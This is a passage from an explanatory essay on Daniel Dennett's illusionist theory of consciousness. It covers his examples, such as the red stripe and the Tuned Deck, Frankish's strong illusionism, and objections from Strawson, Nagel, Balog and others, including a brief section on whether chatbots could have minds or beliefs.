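To explain how people make this mistake, Dennett starts with David Hume's account of causation. When a ball hits a window and the glass breaks, people think they see the ball cause the breakage. Hume argued in 1739 that they see only one event followed by another. After many similar pairs of events, the first makes them expect the second, and they mistake their own expectation for a connection between the ball and the glass. Dennett calls this "Hume's Strange Inversion" because people think they are reacting to the connection, when their reaction is what makes them believe in it.

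Dennett applies the same reasoning to sweetness, funniness and the cuteness of babies. On his account, the brain detects certain facial proportions and produces an urge to cuddle. It also predicts that urge, just as it predicts the unseen back of a solid object. When the urge comes as predicted, the brain registers no error, and the cuteness seems to have been in the baby all along. People therefore think they want to cuddle babies because babies are cute. He thinks a brain that didn't predict its own reactions could still respond to cuteness, but the person would not notice it or be able to talk about it. Hume explained the idea of causation by an inner feeling. Dennett is trying to explain feelings themselves, so he relies on expectations, which a system could have without being conscious.

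Dennett also tells an anecdote about Ned Block, who defends phenomenal consciousness and had criticised his earlier work. Block took a test in which words and nonsense words flashed to the left or right of the centre of a screen. It showed that Block, like most people, processes language mainly in the left half of his brain, which makes words on the right easier. He told Dennett that the words on the left had looked blurry. Dennett asked whether he had trouble with them because they looked blurry, or whether they looked blurry because he was having trouble. Block admitted that he could not tell by introspection. Dennett thinks the trouble probably came first, assuming that there was nothing wrong with Block's eyes. One anecdote cannot establish this, but if Block couldn't tell which came first, the feeling that experience comes before judgment is weak evidence that it does.

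### The red stripe

Dennett's favourite example of something that only seems to exist is a red stripe. Someone stares at a picture of the American flag with its colours inverted, so that green stripes replace the red ones, and then looks at a blank surface. She seems to see a flag with red stripes, but there is no red stripe on the surface. There is none in her eyes either, where the picture has tired some of the light-sensitive cells in a striped pattern that is not red. Dennett holds that there is no red stripe in her mind, although it is tempting to think there must be one because she has to be seeing something.

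Dennett replies that she represents a red stripe, and that the representation need not be red or striped. Tye (2018) agrees with him on this point in *The Grand Illusion*, a mostly critical review of the 2017 book, and notes that the American eagle represents a large country without being large itself. Dennett imagines a drone programmed not to fire on anything marked with a red cross. Its camera turns each frame into numbers, and its computer searches them for a red cross. An internal screen would be useless to it. In the same way, patterns of nerve impulses can lead the brain to judge that there is a red stripe, and this judgment leads the person to say that she seems to see one.

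This refutes the argument that something red must exist because something red seems to exist, but it doesn't explain why the woman's state is so unlike the drone's. The drone represents red crosses too, and few people would suppose that they look red to it. Dennett would presumably answer that the drone doesn't predict its own reactions. But people don't seem to have any particular reaction to pale yellow or navy blue, and colours look too simple to consist of expectations.

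Dennett thinks this simplicity only reflects how coarsely people discriminate. If sight were as coarse as smell, he suggests, a passing bird would just make the sky "go all birdish", and nobody could say what birdishness consisted of. Musicians and wine tasters learn to pick out the parts of what once seemed a single sound or taste.

To bring out the hidden expectations, Dennett invents a Mr Clapgras, who wakes up with his emotional reactions to colours reversed. Clapgras still names and sorts colours correctly, but food now looks so disgusting that he has to eat blindfolded. He is surprised that the sight of a fresh egg in the pan doesn't cheer him up, so he must have been expecting it to without noticing. The story makes it plausible that colours come with many such expectations, but it doesn't show that they come with nothing else, because a believer in qualia can say that Clapgras's qualia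 haven't changed and that he has just stopped liking them.

### Blobs of paint and missing colour

Dennett once saw what he took to be a Canaletto across a room in the North Carolina Museum of Art. He walked up to it, looking forward to the costumes and carriages of the people crossing a sunlit bridge. The picture was Bellotto's view of Dresden, and close up the people were blobs of paint. Dennett (2003), in *Explaining the “Magic” of Consciousness*, argues that his brain had formed an expectation that the arms and hats were there, without filling them in, and that this is why he gasped when they were missing. The gasp is good evidence of an expectation, but his brain might also have filled in some detail, and Dennett accepts that only experiments could settle this.

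Michael Cohen, who had written papers with Dennett, tested a similar expectation about colour with Thomas Botch and Caroline Robertson in *The Limits of Color Awareness during Active, Real-World Vision* (2020). Participants looked freely around real scenes in virtual-reality headsets that tracked their gaze, and the researchers removed the colour from everything except the area around where each person was looking. Almost a third of the participants failed to notice even in the most extreme case, when less than 5 per cent of the display was still in colour. In a second experiment, people deliberately attending to the edges of the scene still missed the loss of colour over a large part of it.

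Most people believe that they see colour almost everywhere they look, so the experiment is strong evidence that they overestimate how much they take in. It is weaker evidence about their experience. The edges of the scene may have looked grey without the participants noticing, or their brains may have supplied the missing colour so that the edges did look colourful to them. Dennett would deny that the edges looking colourful to someone differs from her judging that they are. The experiment cannot settle whether he is right, but it does show how little the brain needs to leave a person convinced that she sees colour everywhere.

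### Real magic and the Tuned Deck

In a 2002 lecture to the Hungarian Academy of Sciences, which became his paper on magic, Dennett complained that people resent explanations of consciousness much as they resent someone who gives away a trick. Lee Siegel, who wrote a book about Indian conjuring, found that when he told people he was writing about magic, they asked whether he meant real magic, by which they meant miracles. He meant conjuring, and he observed that "the magic that is real, that can actually be done, is not real magic". Dennett thinks many of his critics reason the same way about consciousness and conclude that anything brain machinery can produce isn't the real thing.

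He then asks what counts as performing a trick. In the Indian Rope Trick of legend, a boy climbs a rope and vanishes, falls to the ground in pieces, and jumps out of a basket alive. Nobody has ever claimed the large rewards offered for performing it, yet some people sincerely believe they have seen it. If a magician only has to make people believe they saw it, he could hypnotise them, or bribe some of them to persuade the rest. Most people would call that cheating. Dennett argues that the brain may well cheat in this way. It need not produce the Dresden crowd in detail, as long as the person ends up convinced that the detail was there.

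In the 2017 book, Dennett treats magic as something an explanation must do without. In another passage that Vicente and Jorba quote, he writes that, "setting magic aside", it could not seem to people that they find words and images in their minds unless physical things in the brain were playing those roles. He leaves the question of how they do so to future research and says introspection will not answer it. In *Why Are There Minds?* (2017), a Tufts Now interview about the book, he called nature "a bag of tricks".

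Dennett's best example of a bag of tricks is the Tuned Deck, a card trick that Ralph Hull of Crooksville, Ohio, performed for other magicians. Hull told them that the deck was magically tuned. After a spectator chose a card and put it back, Hull riffled the deck, pretended to listen to the cards buzz, and produced the right one. If the magicians suspected one method and acted to prevent it, Hull used another. When they tested for that, he switched again, sometimes back to a method they had already ruled out. None of them ever worked it out. Dennett says that the whole deception was in the word "the" in the trick's name, which led the magicians to look for a single secret when Hull was using several tricks they already knew.

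Dennett suggests that Chalmers unintentionally played the same trick by announcing "the" hard problem. Separate explanations of attention, discrimination and report might together cover everything, and people who feel that something would be left over may have added them up wrongly.

A sceptic can reply that Hull's magicians already knew how to do each of his tricks, whereas nobody has a complete list of the tricks behind consciousness. Until somebody does, calling consciousness a bag of tricks doesn't explain it. Dennett can specify a few. To explain déjà vu, he hypothesises that the brain has a detector that separates new signals from familiar ones, and that each signal reaches it by two routes. If one route is slightly slow, the second copy will match the trace that the first left a few milliseconds earlier, and the person will feel that she has lived through the moment before. A detector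 that misfired would have the same effect, and she couldn't tell by introspection which of the two had happened.

Dennett has less to offer on the larger effects. In the paper on magic, he says that he cannot prove there is no hard problem, just as Chalmers cannot prove there is one. In 2018 he described the brain's virtual machines as "a very promising hunch", since nothing in the nervous system obviously corresponds to the layers of software behind Knuth's glue. He said that talking about representations nobody can yet explain mechanically is like taking out a loan, and he called a project that never repays its loans "vaporware". By that standard, his own theory still needs a mechanical explanation. It is also unclear whether he always meant to provide one. Bayne (2024), in *The stories of Daniel Dennett*, finds that Dennett sometimes treated metaphors such as fame in the brain as placeholders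 for a scientific account, and at other times seemed to deny that anything more precise could replace them.

Hull and his audience agreed on what had to be explained, which was how he found the chosen card. Chalmers also wants felt experience explained, and he thinks even a complete list of the things the brain does would not explain it. The Tuned Deck is a good reason not to trust the feeling that something is left over, since that feeling misled a roomful of experts. Deciding whether it also misleads us about consciousness requires other arguments.

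### Could a machine have the illusion?

If the conscious mind is a virtual machine, anything that runs the right one should be conscious, whatever it is made of. Strawson, in his exchange with Dennett, quotes Dennett's 1993 statement that organisms that behave exactly alike must be exactly alike psychologically. Yet in a 2023 article for *The Atlantic*, Dennett called chatbots "counterfeit people". In *The unimagined preposterousness of counterfeit people*, the blogger noeticengines (2023) found this intriguing because Dennett had rejected philosophical zombies.

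The two positions are compatible. A chatbot can pass for a person in conversation without behaving like one in other ways, and its conversation doesn't show that it runs the right virtual machine. According to The Economist, Dennett doubted in his 2017 book that computers would soon comprehend anything, because they lacked the autonomy and social practices through which humans learn to comprehend.

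Bayne raises a more awkward problem, about belief rather than consciousness. Dennett held that something has beliefs if its behaviour follows patterns that others can predict by treating it as a rational agent. People find it hard not to treat ChatGPT as a rational agent, but Bayne thinks the *Atlantic* article gives reasons to doubt that this settles whether it has beliefs. If so, Dennett needed either a stricter test of when such predictions really work or a further condition for having beliefs.

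## Is an illusion of experience already an experience?

Dennett had called consciousness a user illusion since 1991, but philosophers long had no agreed name for the view that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist. Keith Frankish proposed "illusionism" in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016), and Dennett adopted the word. Critics usually object that the view refutes itself, because having an illusion is already having an experience.

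### What illusionists deny

Frankish explains the view by comparing consciousness with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move things by thought alone. Scientists who met someone with this apparent power could accept it as real and revise physics to account for it. They could accept it as real but explain it by a known force, such as electromagnetism. Or they could suspect a trick and try to find out how it worked.

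He sees the same options for phenomenal consciousness. Chalmers believes it is real and that present-day physical science cannot explain it. Many physicalists, who hold that everything is physical, believe it is real and some process in the brain. Illusionists believe it does not exist and that introspection misleads people into thinking it does.

When someone looks at a ripe tomato, for example, her brain enters a physical state that introspection represents as having a simple felt redness. Frankish calls whatever physical property triggers this representation "quasi-phenomenal". It may be an untidy mixture of features, none of them felt. He borrows a comparison from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, who uses the Penrose triangle, a solid figure that people can draw but could never build. Richard Gregory made an ungainly object that looks just like one from one particular angle, and Humphrey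 thinks introspection is like looking at the brain from such an angle.

Many physicalists hold a milder view, which Frankish calls weak illusionism. They think felt redness exists and is physical, but that people are wrong about some of its features, such as its being private or impossible to describe. Frankish, who defends the strong version, doubts that this position is stable. He asks what makes redness felt, apart from its causing people to believe that it is, if it is neither private nor indescribable and people can be wrong about it. A weak illusionist who has no answer disagrees with him only about terminology.

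Strong illusionism removes the hard problem by denying that the brain produces felt qualities. But illusionists must explain why people are so sure they have them, which Frankish calls the illusion problem. The explanation cannot rely on felt experience at any stage, or the hard problem would return.

Frankish's simplest argument for the view starts from a claim many of its opponents accept, that a zombie would talk about its rich inner life just as people do, and from the same physical causes. If felt qualities play no part in making people believe in them, the belief is not evidence that they exist. Katalin Balog (2023) rejects this argument in *The Abolition of Phenomena*. She is a physicalist who thinks pain is a brain state, so a neuroscientist who explained why people believe they are in pain would be referring to the pain in neuroscientific terms. Her reply seems right. The argument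 threatens the view that felt qualities are not physical, but not her view.

### How well does the label fit Dennett?

Dennett responded to Frankish in the same issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* with *Illusionism as the Obvious Default Theory of Consciousness* (2016). *Not Disillusioned* (Frankish, 2016) summarises Dennett's argument: researchers should thoroughly explore the mundane possibility of an illusion before turning to exotic theories, especially as the exotic ones make few testable predictions.

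In his 2018 exchange with Strawson, Dennett gave the example of people who have watched a magician saw a lady in half. He said they should rule out ordinary methods before proposing time travel or wormholes. Ordinary science has already explained reproduction, growth and self-repair, which once seemed as baffling as consciousness. Dennett's advice about what to try first is hard to dispute, but a researcher can look for an illusion first without believing that there is one.

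Tufts University's *Publications* lists a second paper, *Welcome to Strong Illusionism* (2019), so Dennett accepted the strong version of the label too. But in 2015 he had complained that people dismissed his theory as "the swiftly self-refuting claim that consciousness is an illusion", and in 2018 he told Strawson that "of course, consciousness exists; it just isn't what most people think it is". This is consistent with the label, because Frankish also says that consciousness exists, as long as the word means whatever states people call conscious, whether or not those states have felt qualities.

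Dennett and Frankish differ more over what kind of mistake people make. Dennett told Strawson that the mistake was "a philosopher's illusion", which affects people who reflect on their experience and form a theory about it. Frankish agrees that people make this mistake of judgment, but thinks that introspection may also misrepresent the brain, somewhat as eyesight can misrepresent the length of a line. Dennett's phrase is also hard to reconcile with his attempt to explain why almost everyone thinks consciousness is something more than brain activity.

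In *How rich is the illusion of consciousness?*, François Kammerer calls an illusion "rich" if perception or introspection delivers something false. In a "sparse" illusion, perception or introspection only leaves something out, and people draw the wrong conclusion. His example of a sparse illusion is a stage act in which a woman stands against a dark background with a black cloth over her head. The audience do not see her head, and they think they see that she has none. Kammerer classes Dennett's user illusion as sparse because a desktop icon only leaves out the computer's workings.

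Kammerer thinks sparse illusions are too easy to give up. People who learn how a computer works stop believing it contains little folders, and they readily accept that white light is a mixture of colours. Yet in a large survey of philosophers and philosophy students, 23.3 per cent said zombies were possible, and another 35.6 per cent said they were at least conceivable. Even Kammerer, a physicalist, finds it incredibly hard to think of his own stream of experience as physical. Dennett could reply that anyone can open a computer or hold a prism to the light, whereas nobody has yet shown in detail what lies behind a felt quality. That might explain some of the resistance, but we don't know that the resistance would fade if somebody did show this.

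Some scientists who agree with much of this dislike the word "illusion". The neuroscientist Michael Graziano (2024), in *Illusionism Big and Small*, prefers "caricature". He imagines a photograph of a house that has gone through the photocopier too many times. There is a real house behind the picture, but it is not three inches tall with smudged edges. Graziano considers six candidates for the real thing behind people's talk of consciousness:

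- a magical essence
- nothing at all
- the integration of information in the brain
- a global workspace
- attention
- a deep, selective kind of processing that involves the previous three

He calls the second of these "hard illusionism" and thinks it unlikely, because evolution probably would not have shaped brains to waste energy modelling something that does not exist. This objection does not apply to Frankish, who thinks introspection responds to real physical properties but misdescribes them.

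Dennett had accepted the workspace theory when he compared consciousness to fame, but Graziano's version of it is more useful to him. Graziano argues that a workspace can explain how someone can say there is a red apple in front of him, but not how he can also say he has a subjective experience of it, because the information that has spread through his brain is all about the apple. Graziano suggests that the brain also builds a simplified model of its workspace, and that people are describing this model when they say they are conscious.

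### The objection and the reply

Critics think that no such theory can get started. Their objection runs as follows:

1. It seems to me that I am in pain.
2. If it seems to me that I am in pain, there is already something it is like for me.
3. If there is something it is like for me, I am phenomenally conscious.
4. So phenomenal consciousness exists, and illusionism is false.

In his exchange with Dennett, Strawson wrote that any illusion of conscious experience is "already and necessarily an actual instance" of it. Thomas Nagel had made the same point in his 2017 review of Dennett's latest book for The New York Review of Books. "Every illusion is itself a conscious experience", he wrote, citing Descartes, who thought that his own consciousness was the one thing he could not be deluded about. Nagel concluded that Dennett must think an experience is just a belief, which shows in what a person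 is inclined to say. On that view, the red stripes someone seems to see would be no more real than Santa Claus.

Nagel meant this as a criticism, but it is close to what Dennett says. Strawson quotes a 2007 paper in which Dennett wrote that "there are no real seemings". Dennett added that judgments are about qualia in the way John Updike's novels are about Rabbit Angstrom, who seems like a real person but isn't. Strawson presents this as a change of mind, though Dennett had already made the same point in the 1991 book.

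If seeming is judging, the two sides disagree about premise 2. Dennett accepts that people are in pain and that their pain seems to them to have a felt quality, but he denies that there must be a felt quality for it to seem that way. Strawson and Nagel use "seems" to mean that something appears in experience, which makes premise 2 true by definition, but Dennett would not accept premise 1 in that sense. The argument therefore does not show that illusionists contradict themselves, and critics need an independent reason to believe that people cannot judge that they are having an experience without having it.

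Strawson argues that people know the essential nature of experience just by having it. Dennett replied that cancer patients do not know the essential nature of cancer just by having it, and asked whether Strawson thought he had "papal infallibility". Tye, in his review for Inference, accepts that people can revise what they say about their experience, but points out that the revisions are conscious too. Dennett could agree, since he thinks people are conscious in his sense of the word.

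Still, calling a toothache a "judgment" seems to leave something out. Someone can judge that his blood pressure is high without feeling anything in particular. Frankish (2025) gives a fuller account in *Consciousness is not what it seems*, building on Dennett's idea of fame in the brain. On his account, a famous stimulus also stirs emotions and changes heartbeat and breathing. The brain tracks this whole pattern of reactions in a simplified form, which makes the pattern seem like a single inner quality. Having the illusion of qualia means reacting as one would if directly acquainted with qualia, which includes firmly believing that one is. Frankish asks readers to imagine qualia having all their effects, and then to imagine the same effects without the qualia.

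Many readers will say that they have just imagined a zombie. Frankish answered in 2016 that people are zombies in the technical sense, but that it is wrong to suppose zombies have no inner life. He thinks that somebody who knew everything about these reactions could not clearly imagine a creature that had them all but lacked an inner life like ours. He admits that this is easy to say and that illusionists still have to show how it can be true.

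Balog argues that the experience must exist because, when someone attends to her own pain and thinks about it, the pain itself is part of the thought, which could not occur without it. But even if a brain state is part of the thought, the thinker might be wrong about what kind of state it is. Frankish could accept that the state exists and say that it is merely quasi-phenomenal. He also remarks that mixing iron filings into a representation would not make it represent iron.

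Balog has a better argument about where the idea of felt redness comes from. People can think of unicorns because they know about horses and horns. Felt redness does not seem to consist of simpler parts, so it is hard to see how people could have formed the idea if nothing has ever had it. Frankish suggests that the idea gets its content from its links to other ideas and to people's reactions, and he agrees that working this out will be a major challenge. When Balog called this suggestion hand-waving, Frankish replied that it was at least "hand-waving in the direction of a coherent research programme".

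People who believe in felt qualities also have something to explain. Graziano points out that even if the brain produces feelings, nerve cells must somehow detect them, or nobody could report having one. Any such detector could go wrong. Chalmers avoids this problem by saying that people are directly acquainted with their experiences, without any process that might fail. Frankish objects that this certainty could never carry over to anyone's thoughts or words, because thinking and speaking do depend on such processes.

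### Would you notice if your qualia changed?

Dennett also argued that believers in qualia do not have a clear idea of what they believe in. His example was change blindness. An experimenter might show people a picture of a street and change one car from red to green. If the screen flickers at that moment, viewers often fail to notice, even though the new colour has reached their eyes and altered activity in the visual parts of their brains. Dennett asked believers whether their own qualia would change before they noticed the difference.

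If believers in qualia say yes, then as Frankish explains, they admit that their qualia can change without their knowing, and for all they know this happens constantly. This is less of a problem for them than Dennett suggests. To notice the change, a viewer has to compare the car with how it looked a moment ago, and she could have known how it looked each time without making that comparison. Balog, for one, claims certainty only about an experience that a person is attending to at the time. But believers do have to give up the idea that people know all of their experience just by having it.

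If believers in qualia say that their qualia would stay red until they noticed that the car had turned green, Dennett concludes that qualia are only constructions out of people's judgments. That does not follow, because a shift of attention might cause both the new quale and the judgment that the car is green, without either causing the other. Most people would expect the quale to help the viewer notice the colour, but on this account it does not.

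Believers could also say that they don't know. Frankish finds it unclear what could then settle the matter, but the question may still have an answer that nobody can discover, as with colour phi.

The dilemma is a serious problem for qualia as philosophers have traditionally defined them, because people are supposed to know their qualia directly and without error. It is much less of a problem for weak illusionists, who think that experience is felt but that people often misjudge it. Frankish would again ask them what they mean by "felt".

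### An illusion that is hard to imagine

People who have measured the two lines in a visual illusion still see one as longer, but they easily understand that the lines are equal. Kammerer, in a commentary that Frankish discusses, pointed out that consciousness is different. People are strongly inclined to believe that they are conscious, and they can also hardly make sense of the suggestion that they only seem to be.

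Kammerer's explanation is that people are born with a simple theory of how perception goes wrong. On this theory, someone who hallucinates a snake is in the same state of mind as someone who sees one, but there is no snake. Someone who hallucinated a pain would likewise be in the same state of mind as someone who is really aware of a pain, but there would be no pain. Since that state of mind includes the pain, he would both have the pain and not have it. The everyday idea of an illusion therefore leads to a contradiction when people apply it to experience. Illusionists need a more technical idea, such as a false representation that the brain regularly produces and that persists even when the person knows it is false.

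If Kammerer is right, people would find premise 2 obvious whether or not it was true. Frankish acknowledges that this does not make illusionism true. Similarly, explaining why human brains cannot conceive of two and two making five would not make it any more possible. But Nagel's case relies heavily on what he calls "glaringly obvious", and Kammerer has given a reason to trust that sense of obviousness less.

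### Does illusionism deny suffering?

Strawson thought Dennett's view was monstrous as well as false. If Dennett is right, he wrote, "no one has ever really suffered", despite all the disease, torture and slavery in history. He hoped that no future roboticist with great power over people's lives would ever believe it.

Dennett called this a misrepresentation of his view. He compared Strawson to Christians who feared that society would collapse if people stopped believing in the immortal soul, and to Philipp Melanchthon, who wanted a Christian prince to suppress Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. These comparisons may calm the fear that believing illusionism is dangerous, but they don't explain how anyone can suffer if pain has no felt quality.

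Dennett's other work suggests a better answer. He never denied that pain seizes people's attention, frightens them, ruins their plans and makes them desperate for it to stop. Frankish mentions people with pain asymbolia, who recognise that they are in pain but do not find it unpleasant or distressing. Their condition suggests that much of what is bad about pain lies in how people react to it. A believer in felt qualities can reply that distress is a feeling too, so the example does not show that the reactions would be bad if nobody felt them.

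Balog develops the worry with an imaginary scientist called Zombie-Mary, who knows a great deal about human bodies and brains but has never felt anything. When she sees a road accident, she feels no horror or sadness. Balog argues that Zombie-Mary could not understand why pain is bad, and that if illusionism is true, everyone is like her. But Balog also says that Zombie-Mary is a physical duplicate of an ordinary woman, so her heart would race, and she might run to help and lie awake that night thinking about the victims. This makes it much harder to think of her as indifferent to suffering.

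Balog also cites a 2007 study which found that the more people think a creature can have experiences, the more they want to avoid harming it. She suggests that illusionists might therefore come to care less about others. This is doubtful, because illusionists still believe that other people are in pain and that pain matters to them. Balog accepts that if illusionism were true, people would have to believe it whatever the consequences. Illusionists do find it harder to say which reactions amount to suffering. They cannot say that suffering begins where felt pain does, so they need another way to decide whether an animal suffers when its reactions only partly resemble those of people.
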